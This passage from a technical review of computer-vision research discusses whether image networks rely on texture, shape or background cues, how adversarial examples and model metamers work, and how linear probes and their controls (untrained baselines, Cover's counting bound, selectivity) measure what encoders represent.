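Part of the disagreement comes from the word "texture". For Geirhos and colleagues, a texture is any region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a picture full of bottles counts as a bottle texture even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues use the word for fine surface detail and repeating patterns, and would count much of the bottle picture as local shape. The results themselves are easier to reconcile, since both sets suggest that the older networks get much of their evidence from small regions. Burgert and colleagues undermine the claim that this evidence is mostly surface pattern, and that convolutional networks in general are like this. With a modern training procedure, the same ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy under the finer shuffling.

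Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further problems with the conflict images. People asked to name the textures in them often disagreed, with an agreement score of only 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, when allowed to choose any of the 1,000 labels, named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. The ratio of shape answers to texture answers does not show how often a network recognised either. As Kim and colleagues point out, a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same ratio as one that gets 80% and 20%.

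Their replacement presents each cue separately. It uses ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. Each image's score is one divided by the correct label's position in the network's ranking, so second place scores 1/2. The average over the shape images is the shape sensitivity $S$, the average over the texture images is the texture sensitivity $T$, and the preference for texture is $T/(S+T)$. For a standard ResNet-50, this preference was 0.49, almost exactly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the original conflict images. Across 32 differently trained ResNet-50s, the more accurate ones tended to be more sensitive to both cues.

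These figures measure how well a network can use each cue when no other is available, and only for categories in which that cue is especially informative. They don't show which cue a network would follow for a cat. Still, after three rounds of testing, the claim that networks trained on ImageNet rely on texture where people rely on shape is too simple. It holds for some networks on one set of images.

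Newer encoders favour shape more strongly. Kim and colleagues tested three versions each of OpenCLIP (a public counterpart of CLIP) and DINOv2, and all six favoured shape. In Burgert and colleagues' tests, CLIP's vision transformer came closest to people in nearly every comparison. Captions also seem to increase the preference for shape in smaller networks. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding language guidance to ordinary training with labels made encoders favour shape markedly more on conflict images made from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports a similar change after training designed to emphasise edges, but describes it only as a change of preference, because a conflict test cannot establish what a network strictly relies on. Its networks also lost more accuracy than the baseline when the pieces of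 an image were rearranged, which is better evidence that they depend on shape.

### Parts in the wrong places

An object's shape depends on how its parts are arranged as well as on the shape of each part. People see at once that something is wrong with a bear whose head is on backwards, and several experiments have tested whether networks are sensitive to such changes at all.

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested people and networks on silhouettes, which have no texture. When they rearranged the parts of a silhouette, people had trouble recognising the object but the networks were hardly worse than before. When they kept the overall shape but made the outline jagged, the networks had trouble and people were hardly worse. Baker and Elder (2022) later cut animal silhouettes across the middle, flipped one half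 from left to right and rejoined the halves, which left the local outline almost intact. People were less accurate on these animals than on the normal ones, but the networks did about as well on both. The same was true of a network trained on repainted pictures, like the one that had preferred shape in the conflict test. A network may therefore need only the right ears and paws, in any arrangement, to label a cat-shaped patch of elephant skin "cat".

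Networks can still use some shape information. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, gave three convolutional networks drawings of 61 everyday objects. The networks named about 80 to 90% of the colour versions correctly. Accuracy fell by some 15 points for grey versions and by a further 30 for plain silhouettes, but was still far above chance. For nine invented shapes, the networks' outputs also grouped spiky shapes together and smooth shapes together, as people do, whereas a comparison of pixels would group tall shapes together. Both findings fit with Baker's, because spikiness and recognisable parts such as an ear are local properties.

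Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, tested more directly whether arrangement matters, and avoided the false edges that come from cutting up pictures. They trained a network whose units each receive input from a small patch, as in a BagNet, and then froze it. A second network learned to label objects from the frozen network's output, with the positions either intact or scrambled. If arrangement carries no useful information, scrambling should make no difference.

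Taking in larger regions of the image helped only a little on ImageNet and on a collection of animal photographs, but a great deal on 75,471 hand-drawn sketches, which contain only outlines. Farahat and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks can learn how parts fit together, up to an intermediate scale, to the extent that the training images require it. Even within ImageNet, the networks relied on the arrangement of parts more for some classes than for others. The insensitivity that Baker found is thus better explained by training on photographs than by a limit of the networks' design.

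### Backgrounds and places

Backgrounds are more obviously shortcuts than textures, because grass is not part of a cow. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a commercial labelling service on photographs of cows. It identified a cow on an alpine pasture with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal.

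Beery and colleagues' main experiment used automatic wildlife cameras, which stay in one place and take a picture whenever something warm or moving passes, so the pictures don't reflect a photographer's habits. They trained an Inception-v3 network on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures taken at those locations on other days and at nine new locations. The region and overall mix of animals were much the same for the familiar and new locations. The network mislabelled 19% of the animals at familiar locations and 41% at new ones.

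Cropping each picture to a box around the animal reduced the error rates to 8% at training locations and 20% at new ones. If the background alone had caused the difference, cropping should have removed most of it. The remaining difference could come from background still inside the box, or from the lighting and camera angle, which also change with location. The experiment shows that the network had learned something tied to particular places, but it doesn't identify what.

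Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, tested the effect of backgrounds by cutting objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasting them onto other backgrounds. They used nine broad classes, such as dog, fish and vehicle. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 labelled 96.2% of the original pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 82.3% with backgrounds from other pictures of the same class, so cutting and pasting lowered accuracy considerably even when the scene still suited the object. With backgrounds from random classes, accuracy fell to 76.3%. The misleading scene explains this further drop of 6 points. For the other ImageNet-trained networks, the gap between same-class and random-class backgrounds was between 8 and 14 points.

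Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made a network give the background's class. Mismatched backgrounds that weren't specially chosen caused far fewer errors. More accurate networks were better at classifying images from the background alone, but they lost less accuracy when the background changed. People use context too, so sensitivity to the scene counts against a category-level representation only when the scene overrides an object that is in plain view.

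Current networks still have this sensitivity. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects from 918 ImageNet classes onto 1,137 backgrounds from which they had removed the original object. They ranked each pairing by how unrelated the pasted object was to the one it replaced. To measure this, they used the classification head's weights for each label, and took the distance between labels $i$ and $j$ to be

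$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert w_j\rVert},$$

averaged, after rescaling, over ten networks. Labels whose weights point in similar directions, such as two kinds of bird, have a small distance.

All 35 networks that Bersch and colleagues tested, including CLIP, became steadily less accurate as the distance between object and background grew, losing 9 to 19 percentage points from the closest pairings to the furthest. When shown only the background, six representative networks still chose the missing object's label 13.3% of the time, far more often than chance. The decline occurred mostly with natural scenes. Against some backgrounds, often man-made ones, networks did better with less related objects. The decline also did not appear when distance was measured by WordNet, a dictionary-like hierarchy of meanings. These networks depend on the kind of relatedness that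 helps to tell pictures apart, which only partly matches how people classify things.

### Changes that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly to make a network give the wrong label. Unlike with the altered images discussed so far, people usually don't notice the change. A program calculates how a small change in each pixel value would affect the wrong label's score, then shifts every value a little in the direction that raises it. Because an image has so many pixel values, these tiny shifts can add up to a large change in the score.

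Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the invisible changes that fool a classifier exploit patterns it has learned, and that these patterns really do predict the label in ordinary photographs. They changed each training picture slightly so that a network would give it a different label, then treated that label as correct. A picture that plainly shows a dog might now be labelled a cat. A new network trained on these pictures did far better than guessing when tested on normal photographs with normal labels.

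The training pictures looked as badly mislabelled as those in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with random labels, where accuracy on new images stayed at chance. The new network could not have learned anything true about cats from the visible dogs, so it must have learned from the faint patterns that the program had added. Those patterns must also be present in real photographs of cats, or learning them would not have helped the network recognize cats there. Such a pattern is a shortcut, like the snow behind a husky, but people can't see it and so wouldn't think to test for it. The experiment doesn't prove that every adversarial example works like this, but it does show that a network can classify new photographs accurately by using patterns that no list of visible cues would include.

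An adversarial example looks unchanged to people, but the network classifies it differently. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) did the opposite, making images that look different to people but get the same label from the network. They started from noise and adjusted the pixels until the activations at a chosen layer nearly matched those produced by a natural image. They called these images model metamers, after the term for physically different lights that look the same colour. Because the activations nearly match at the chosen layer, they also nearly match at later layers, and the network gives both images the same label.

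Metamers for early layers generally looked like the original picture. Most networks' metamers for late layers were unrecognisable to people, and often to other networks. People recognised metamers from networks trained on adversarial examples more often, but still not reliably.

A category-level representation of dogs has to be absent when there is no dog. If an image that looks like coloured noise puts a late layer into almost the same state as a photograph of a dog, that state does not meet this requirement for all possible images. It might still do so for all the photographs the network is likely to receive, because such matching images, called metamers, only turn up when someone deliberately makes them. How much this matters depends on whether the question is about performance in practice or about what the internal state represents.

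### Similar errors from different causes

Making metamers requires access to a network's activations. The other tests in this section use only the network's labels to infer what it relies on, and the same label can have different causes inside the network. For example, a network that fails to recognise a drawing of a chair may have no representation that drawn and photographed chairs share, or it may have one in its middle layers that the later layers don't use.

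In *The representation of object drawings and sketches in deep convolutional neural networks*, Singer, Seeliger and Hebart (2020) showed VGG-16 the same 42 objects as photographs, line drawings and very simplified sketches. People named nearly all of the objects in every form, but the network did well only on the photographs. For each form, Singer and colleagues then measured how much each layer's activations differed between every pair of objects. In the middle layers, pairs that were far apart as photographs tended to be far apart as drawings too, but this agreement dropped sharply in the later layers.

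Retraining only the later layers, on about 50 drawings per class, enabled the network to label drawings about as well as photographs. The earlier layers, trained only on photographs, therefore already held enough information to recognise a drawn object. One would have concluded the opposite from the original network's answers. Retraining made no such difference for the simplified sketches.

Bersch and colleagues report something similar within single images. They took a vision transformer's classification head, which the network normally applies only to the CLS token, and applied it to the final vector of each patch. For some of the images that the network got wrong, the head classified many patches as the correct object, but the CLS token did not reflect this. A simple rule that took the patches into account raised accuracy by up to 5.7 percentage points on the images used to develop it.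 In most of the errors on badly mismatched backgrounds, however, the patches also held little sign of the object. The predicted labels alone could not have distinguished these two kinds of error.

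## How linear probes read categories from inside a network

Singer and colleagues retrained part of a network and found that its activation vectors held enough information to recognise drawings it had mislabelled. A more common method, which needs less computation, is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activation vectors as input and predicts a property the researcher chooses, such as whether the picture shows a dog.

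### The procedure

The researcher first freezes the network, so that its weights cannot change, then runs labelled pictures through it and saves each picture's activation vector at one layer. The probe learns to predict the labels from these vectors alone. It has the same form as a classification head, but applies its own weights $W$ and constants $b$ to the activation vector $h$:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W h + b)$$

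Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new pictures and repeats the procedure with a separate probe for each layer. *Substance or Style* (Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues, 2023) explains that the encoder is frozen because otherwise nobody could tell whether the information was already there or the extra training had added it.

Suppose a layer has only two units, and two pictures of dogs and two of cats produce the training vectors in the table below. Neither unit alone can separate the dogs from the cats. The first unit's values are 2 and 4 for the dogs and 1 and 3 for the cats, so any threshold misclassifies at least one picture. With two labels, the formula reduces to a single score, $s = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + b$, and the probability of "dog" is $1/(1+e^{-s})$.

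If the weights start at zero, the probe gives every picture a probability of 0.5. In one training step (of size 1), each picture's vector, multiplied by the error in its probability, is added to the weights. The error is +0.5 for each dog and −0.5 for each cat, so

$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(2,1)+(4,3)\big] - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1,2)+(3,4)\big] = (1,-1).$$

The constant $b$ stays at zero because the four errors cancel out. The score is now the first unit's activation minus the second's.

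| Picture | Activation vector | Score | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training dog | (2, 1) | 1 | 0.73 |
| Training dog | (4, 3) | 1 | 0.73 |
| Training cat | (1, 2) | −1 | 0.27 |
| Training cat | (3, 4) | −1 | 0.27 |
| New dog | (5, 3) | 2 | 0.88 |
| New dog | (2, 3) | −1 | 0.27 |
| New cat | (2, 5) | −3 | 0.05 |
| New cat | (0, 1) | −1 | 0.27 |

The probe gets all four training pictures right and three of the four new ones, so its accuracy on new pictures is 75%. It divides the plane along the line where the two activations are equal. In a real layer with hundreds of units, the boundary between two labels is a flat surface in a space of hundreds of dimensions. Two sets of vectors are linearly separable if such a boundary can divide them without error.

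### The first measurements, layer by layer

Alain and Bengio (2016) named the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once without affecting it. They probed three convolutional networks: a small one for handwritten digits, and Inception v3 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

ResNet-50 has 16 blocks of layers. Alain and Bengio averaged each block's output over all positions in the image and trained a probe on the resulting vector. A probe on the input picture had an error of 99%. The error then fell at every block except the eighth, where it rose by one percentage point.

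| Blocks | Numbers in the vector | Error at the first of these blocks | Error at the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 256 | 94% | 88% |
| 4–7 | 512 | 87% | 76% |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 77% | 51% |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 41% | 31% |

A longer vector gives the probe more inputs, which could explain some of the improvement from one row to the next, but not the improvement within a row, where the length stays the same. Inception v3 showed the same steady trend, although each of its probes received only 1,000 randomly chosen activations.

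This result is consistent with information theory because, as Alain and Bengio explain, a linear probe measures how easy information is to use. Each layer computes its output only from the layer before, so it cannot contain more information about the label than that layer did, but it can make the information easier to use. They compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the same image file as raw code. The printout contains at least as much information, but nobody could recognize the lion from it quickly.

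They attribute the trend to the training objective. The network's own classification head is linear, so training pushes the last layer's vectors towards being linearly separable. They argue that any separability in earlier layers is a by-product. They don't test this explanation, and they think the regularity of the trend deserves further study.

They also showed that probes can reveal problems that don't show up in a network's error. They built a 128-layer network with an extra connection that bypassed the first half. It trained successfully, but probes showed that no useful signal passed through the bypassed layers.

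### Layers and patches in vision transformers

At each layer, a vision transformer produces one vector per patch and one for the CLS token, so researchers must choose which vectors to probe. In the largest DINOv3 encoder, Siméoni and colleagues found that classification accuracy rose smoothly from layer to layer, much as in ResNet-50. Performance on geometric tasks, such as estimating distances, peaked around layer 32 and then declined slightly.

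DINOv3 is trained without a labelling head, so Alain and Bengio's explanation cannot cover this case as it stands. A broader version might, because DINOv3's training task also applies to the last layer's output and could favour arranging that output in a way that happens to separate categories.

The last layer is not always the best one to probe. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 90,000 probes on 15 vision transformers and 18 image collections. The transformers included DINOv2, DINOv3 and others trained with labels. The researchers averaged each image's patch vectors, leaving out the CLS token.

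They also probed eight points within each layer. After self-attention, a transformer layer expands each vector, applies a simple function to every number in it, and shrinks it again. The expanded vector, taken just after that function, gave the best accuracy in 64.8% of the 270 combinations of encoder and collection. The layer's final output, which researchers usually probe, was best in 5.9%. The expanded vector is usually longer than the output, which helps a probe. But the vector just before the function is equally long and was best far less often, so length does not fully explain the difference.

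Where to probe mattered most for pictures unlike ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, probing a mid-sized DINOv3 encoder at the best point was only 0.1 percentage points more accurate than probing its final output. On Quickdraw, a collection of quick doodles, probing at the best point raised accuracy from 61% to 68%. These gains are upper limits, because Odonnat and colleagues chose the best point using the test results. In another experiment, they trained probes on clean photographs and tested them on corrupted ones. The best layer tended to be earlier when the corruption was worse. This fits Singer and colleagues' finding that drawings and photographs of the same objects are more alike in a network's middle layers than in its later ones.

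Researchers can also follow a category through the layers without training a probe. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) applies the network's own classification head to the CLS token at each layer and records where the correct label first ranks highest. This is a stricter test than a probe because the information must already be in the form the head uses.

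*Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) shows that linear probes can miss information about objects that an encoder still carries. It examines encoders that developers had trained further as part of systems that combine vision and language. In some of these encoders, linear probes recovered objects less well than before the extra training. In one system, Molmo, probes on later layers of the language model recovered objects almost as well as probes on the original encoder had. The language model receives the picture only through the encoder, so the encoder's output must have contained the information in a form that the first probes missed.

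### Scoring encoders trained without labels

An encoder trained without labels does not output category labels, so researchers usually evaluate it by the accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet. Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019), in *Self-labelling via Simultaneous Clustering and Representation Learning*, already described this as the standard approach. They reasoned that a linear classifier can do little by itself, so a good score must depend heavily on the encoder.

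According to Siméoni and colleagues, the best score for a self-supervised encoder rose from 38.2% in 2018 to 75.3% in 2020 and 88.4% for DINOv3 in 2025. A 22-billion-weight transformer trained with labels had reached 89.5% under a slightly different procedure. The table gives Siméoni and colleagues' results for six encoders. Each probe learned only from ordinary ImageNet pictures, and its weights stayed the same for the other three tests. ObjectNet is a set of deliberately difficult object pictures.

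| Encoder | Trained on | ImageNet | Artistic renditions | Sketches | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franca | images | 84.8% | 67.6% | 49.5% | 54.5% |
| Web-DINO | images | 85.9% | 75.6% | 64.0% | 69.7% |
| DINOv2 | images | 87.3% | 81.1% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| DINOv3 | images | 88.4% | 91.1% | 71.3% | 79.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | images and captions | 89.1% | 92.2% | 71.8% | 78.6% |
| PEcore | images and captions | 89.3% | 92.2% | 71.9% | 80.2% |

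Franca scores about one point below Web-DINO on ImageNet but more than 14 points below it on sketches, so models with similar ImageNet scores can differ widely on other images. The sketch results are also better evidence of a category-level representation. If a boundary fitted to photographs of dogs also puts most drawings of dogs on the correct side, the vectors for drawn and photographed dogs must have something in common. They may share several separate cues rather than a single state for "dog", because a weighted sum can combine cues, as in the earlier example of fur and collars, and different cues may be decisive in different pictures.

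The labels enter this procedure through the probe, which usually learns from more than a million labelled pictures. The encoder represents pictures in a way that makes a weighted sum enough to tell the categories apart. Asano and colleagues provide some evidence that doesn't depend on a probe. Their network sorted pictures into groups of equal size and learned to predict those groups. When the researchers inspected the groups, they found that some captured whole ImageNet classes. Requiring equal sizes suits ImageNet, however, because its creators gathered similar numbers of pictures for most classes.

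Which categories a linear probe can decode depends on how the network was trained. A probe on DINOv3 identified plant and animal species more accurately than one on PEcore (89.8% vs. 87.0%), but it was less accurate on traffic signs (87.5% vs. 94.8%) and much less accurate on one collection of products (65.2% vs. 80.7%). Recognising signs and products often involves reading characters, which Siméoni and colleagues say is harder to learn without text paired with the images.

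Probe accuracy also depends on the training task. *ViTAMINS* (2026) lists ImageNet probe scores for three transformers of the same size. The one trained with labels reached 81.8%, whereas MAE and SimMIM, which learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures, reached 68.0% and 56.7%. Learning from pictures without labels therefore does not guarantee that categories will be easy to decode.

Encoders also keep a lot of information unrelated to categories. Rashtchian and colleagues altered ImageNet pictures in 30 ways, for example by blurring them or changing their colours, and trained small nonlinear probes to identify the alteration. For six encoders, including CLIP and MAE, the probes were right 93% to 98% of the time. Even when "dog" is easy to decode, the vectors for pictures of dogs still differ.

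### Pictures with several objects

ImageNet gives each picture one label, but most scenes contain several things. Khajuria, Dias and colleagues (*Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders*, 2024) tested what encoders represent about each object in a scene. They used 16,288 photographs from COCO, a collection in which people have outlined the objects. Each photograph contained one of two primary objects, such as a cat or a dog, and one of four secondary objects, such as a bench, chair, couch or bed. They balanced the combinations so that a probe could not guess the secondary object from the primary one.

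One study trained linear probes on the CLS token, on the average of the patches covering an object, and on single patches. For BLIP, an encoder trained with captions, probes for the primary object reached 91% accuracy from the CLS token and 92% from the object's own patches. For the secondary object, accuracy was only 66% from the CLS token, compared with 81% from the object's own patches. Guessing would give 50% for primary objects and 25% for secondary ones, so accuracies can be compared between tokens for the same object, but not directly between the two kinds of object. The CLS token, which a classification head would normally use, had lost information about the secondary object that was still available in that object's patches.

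The patches also mixed information about the objects. A probe could identify the primary object with 89% accuracy from the patches covering the secondary one. Because of self-attention, a patch that shows only a cushion may also carry information about the dog beside it. A version of CLIP built on a ResNet, whose convolutional layers have no self-attention, mixed the objects less.

The encoders differed in ways that partly reflected their training. In a transformer trained to give each ImageNet picture one label, probes identified the primary object almost as accurately from a random patch of the picture as from the CLS token (84% compared with 88%). Probes on its CLS token identified both objects together with 49% accuracy, the lowest of any encoder, where guessing would give 12.5%. The CLS token of a large CLIP encoder gave the highest accuracy, 66%, and was the only one to outperform the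 objects' own patches. The self-supervised encoders DINO and DINOv2 were slightly worse at representing secondary objects but kept the objects more separate.

In several encoders, including BLIP and DINOv2, the secondary object became harder to decode in the last few layers. In a larger version of BLIP, accuracy from the object's own patches fell from 87% at layer 20 to 73% at layer 23. Khajuria and colleagues suspect this happens because the training objective favours what matters for the caption. In the smaller BLIP, CLS accuracy for primary objects was 100% when BLIP's caption mentioned the object and 87% when it did not. This fits their explanation, although objects left out of a caption may also be smaller or partly hidden.

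Khajuria and colleagues acknowledge that telling a cat from a dog could depend on a single feature, so they also trained probes to distinguish 20 other kinds of object. Encoders that did well on the first task tended to do well on the second. None of these results shows that the network uses the information in the patches. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes a transformer trained to count objects, in which the patches from which a probe could best read the count no longer affected the transformer's answer.

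### Choices that change the score

Probe scores also depend on how researchers train the probe. *CanViT* uses ImageNet's full training set, with each picture cropped in 8 or 10 ways, and an automated search for the best training settings. The resulting probes reach 81.4% for the smallest of the five DINOv3 encoders tested and 87.7% for the largest. The search selected settings by their scores on the same pictures used for the final results, so those results are slightly inflated. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) also reports the best result from five learning rates, with separate scores for the CLS token alone and for the CLS token combined with the average of the patches.

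At the other extreme, *Norm or Direction?* (2026) uses only ten training pictures per class. With so few examples, a probe can easily latch on to accidental features of the training pictures. The usual safeguard is regularisation, which penalises large weights. If $X$ holds the activation vectors, one per row, and $Y$ contains +1 for each picture's correct label and −1 for every other label, the probe's weights are

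$$W^* = \arg\min_W \; \lVert XW - Y\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W\rVert^2 .$$

The first term measures the probe's errors, and the second is a penalty on the size of its weights. The constant $\lambda$, here 0.1, sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-unit example, further training without the penalty would keep scaling up the weights $(1,-1)$, making the probe more confident without changing any of its answers. In a layer with many units, the penalty can also change the answers, because it discourages large weights on units that help with only a few training pictures. Alain and Bengio warned that a probe with too many inputs could fit even random labels, as Zhang and colleagues' networks had, which would make its training score uninformative.

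The penalty makes the scale of the activations important, because a unit with small values needs large weights to influence the result. Siméoni and colleagues found that a few entries in DINOv3's vectors were extremely large for every picture but carried little information. They recommend rescaling the vectors before using them. The network's final normalisation works well for the last layer, but applying it to earlier layers made some results worse.

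Researchers can also replace the linear probe with a small neural network. Rashtchian and colleagues found that adding one hidden layer made it easier to identify how a picture had been altered. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* acknowledges that a nonlinear probe might recover object information that a linear one misses. Khajuria and colleagues used only linear probes because, when a more powerful probe succeeds, it is hard to tell how much of the result comes from the probe itself.

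A more powerful probe does not always perform better, though. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) compares two probes that estimate distances in a scene from a vision transformer's activations. The linear probe had 769 adjustable numbers and an average error of 0.875 metres at its best layer. The nonlinear probe had about 197,000 adjustable numbers and could in principle have matched it, but its error was 0.92 metres because it overfitted the training pictures.

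## What a probe's accuracy does and does not prove

Suppose a linear probe separates dogs from cats with 95% accuracy. The probe may have found an internal state that the encoder produces for all pictures of dogs. But the probe also has thousands of weights fitted to labelled pictures, and these can produce a high score without such a state. Researchers have devised several checks for this problem, most of them for language models.

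### More dimensions than pictures

The last activation vector of ResNet-50 has 2,048 entries. A probe that sorts pictures into two groups has one weight for each entry and a constant, so it has 2,049 adjustable numbers. Imagine that someone labels 2,049 pictures +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. The probe reproduces every label if its weights satisfy

$$w \cdot h_i + b = y_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, 2049.$$

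These are 2,049 linear equations with 2,049 unknowns. They have a solution for every possible set of labels if the activation vectors are in general position, meaning here that no hyperplane (a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space) passes through all of them. *Capacity of Group-invariant Linear Readouts from Equivariant Representations* (2021) notes that points drawn from a Gaussian distribution that varies in every direction are in general position with probability one. The probe can therefore score 100% on its training pictures even though the labels are meaningless.

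With more pictures than this, some labellings become impossible, but at first very few. Thomas Cover counted them in 1965. For $m$ points in general position and $n$ adjustable numbers, his formula, which *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) writes out, gives the number of labellings that a hyperplane can produce:

$$C(n,m) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\binom{m-1}{k}.$$

In the earlier example with two units and four training pictures, $n$ is 3 and $m$ is 4, so a line can produce $2(1+3+3)=14$ of the 16 possible labellings. The four points are the corners of a rectangle, and the two labellings that a line cannot produce are those in which each label belongs to two opposite corners.

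Cover's proof adds one point at a time, as *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) explains. If a hyperplane that produces the existing labels can also pass through the new point, tilting it slightly puts the point on either side, so the old labelling extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in only one. Passing through the point uses up one adjustable number, so $C(n-1,m)$ labellings extend in two ways, and

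$$C(n,m+1) = C(n,m) + C(n-1,m).$$

For the 2,048-dimensional layer, hyperplanes can produce every labelling of up to 2,049 pictures. By the formula, the share they can produce falls to about 94% at 4,000 pictures, exactly half at 4,098 and about 6% at 4,200. ImageNet has roughly 1,280 training pictures per class, so a probe trained on two classes has about 2,560 vectors to separate and could fit almost any labelling of them.

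Real activation vectors may not be in general position, and *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) points out that fewer labellings are separable when they aren't. For example, if all of a layer's vectors lay in a flat 500-dimensional part of the space, the guarantee would hold only up to 501 pictures, which is still enough to make the training score worthless in a small experiment.

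High accuracy on new pictures cannot be explained by memorising the training pictures, but it does not show that the encoder learned anything or that the probe relies on the category.

### Probing a network before training

A probe's accuracy on a trained network can be compared with its accuracy on the same network before training, when the weights are random. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made this comparison in *What shapes feature representations?*, using artificial images whose properties they could control. One set of images combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, with 100 versions of each combination. The other showed large letters built from small copies of a different letter, with the large letter as the shape and the small one as the texture.

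Linear probes can decode all of these properties from the upper layers of untrained networks well above chance. They decoded colour perfectly from an untrained ResNet-50 and from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. Shape was harder to decode, and texture harder still. In the letter images, probes identified both the large and the small letter more than 60% of the time from the same AlexNet layer and about 25% of the time from ResNet-50, compared with 4.3% by chance.

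A network with random weights still preserves information about a picture, because each unit adds up pixel values in some fixed way. Pictures that differ in colour therefore generally produce different activations, and training the probe finds a combination of activations that tells them apart. A perfect score for colour after the network has been trained would not be evidence that this training created a representation of colour. The relevant figure is the change from the untrained network's score, and a score that is already 100% cannot rise.

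Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks to name one property while the other two varied independently. Training made the named property easier to decode, unless accuracy was already at ceiling. It made the other two harder to decode than in the untrained network, though accuracy stayed above chance. Someone who probed only a network trained to name shapes would still be able to decode texture, and might conclude that the network had learned texture too, even though training had made texture harder to decode.

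Objects in photographs usually have several properties that go together. In another experiment, networks were trained on images in which two properties predicted the label equally well. After training, one property was easier to decode than the other, and it was always the one that had been easier to decode from the untrained network. When shape and colour both predicted the label, colour could be decoded almost perfectly from AlexNet, while shape was harder to decode from two of its upper layers than before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, shape was easier to decode.

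If every husky in the training pictures stands on snow, and snow is easier to decode from the untrained network than a husky's build, training may favour the snow as a shortcut and leave the build harder to decode than it was at the start. An experiment without images suggests that the shortcut need not be the better predictor. Hermann and Lampinen gave a small network inputs with an easy feature, which a weighted sum could extract, and a difficult one, which required a nonlinear combination. The network preferred the easy feature even when it predicted the label only 80% of the time and the difficult one did so 90% of the time.

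*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that the order in which features are learned also influences how they are represented. Its vision experiments were based on this work, with somewhat simpler shapes and textures. For object categories, these findings are a reason to report a probe's score on the untrained network beside its score on the trained one, and to probe for the properties that accompany a category as well as for the category itself.

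### Random labels for things that recur

An untrained network shows what training adds, but not how much of a score comes from the probe's own ability to learn arbitrary labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for ELMo, a language model. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the model's activation vector for the word. In the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a part of speech at random and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might count as a verb wherever it occurred. The probe could learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They called the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity:

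$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}.$$

The table gives their results for the first layer of ELMo. The restricted linear probe can use only ten combinations of the activations, and the small nonlinear probe has only ten hidden units.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
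| Linear, restricted | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer with 1,000 units raised the probe's accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points but raised its accuracy on arbitrary labels by more than 20 points, so its good score on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, a common way of limiting a probe by switching off random units during training, did not reliably increase selectivity, the gap between the two accuracies. Smaller probes, fewer training examples and penalties on large weights could all increase it with little loss of accuracy on the real task, though only at some settings.

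Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second, and 96.3% on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors. The second layer was barely ahead of the untrained network in accuracy, but it had the highest selectivity, at 31.4 compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the untrained network rely on recognising individual words, which is harder to do from the second layer.

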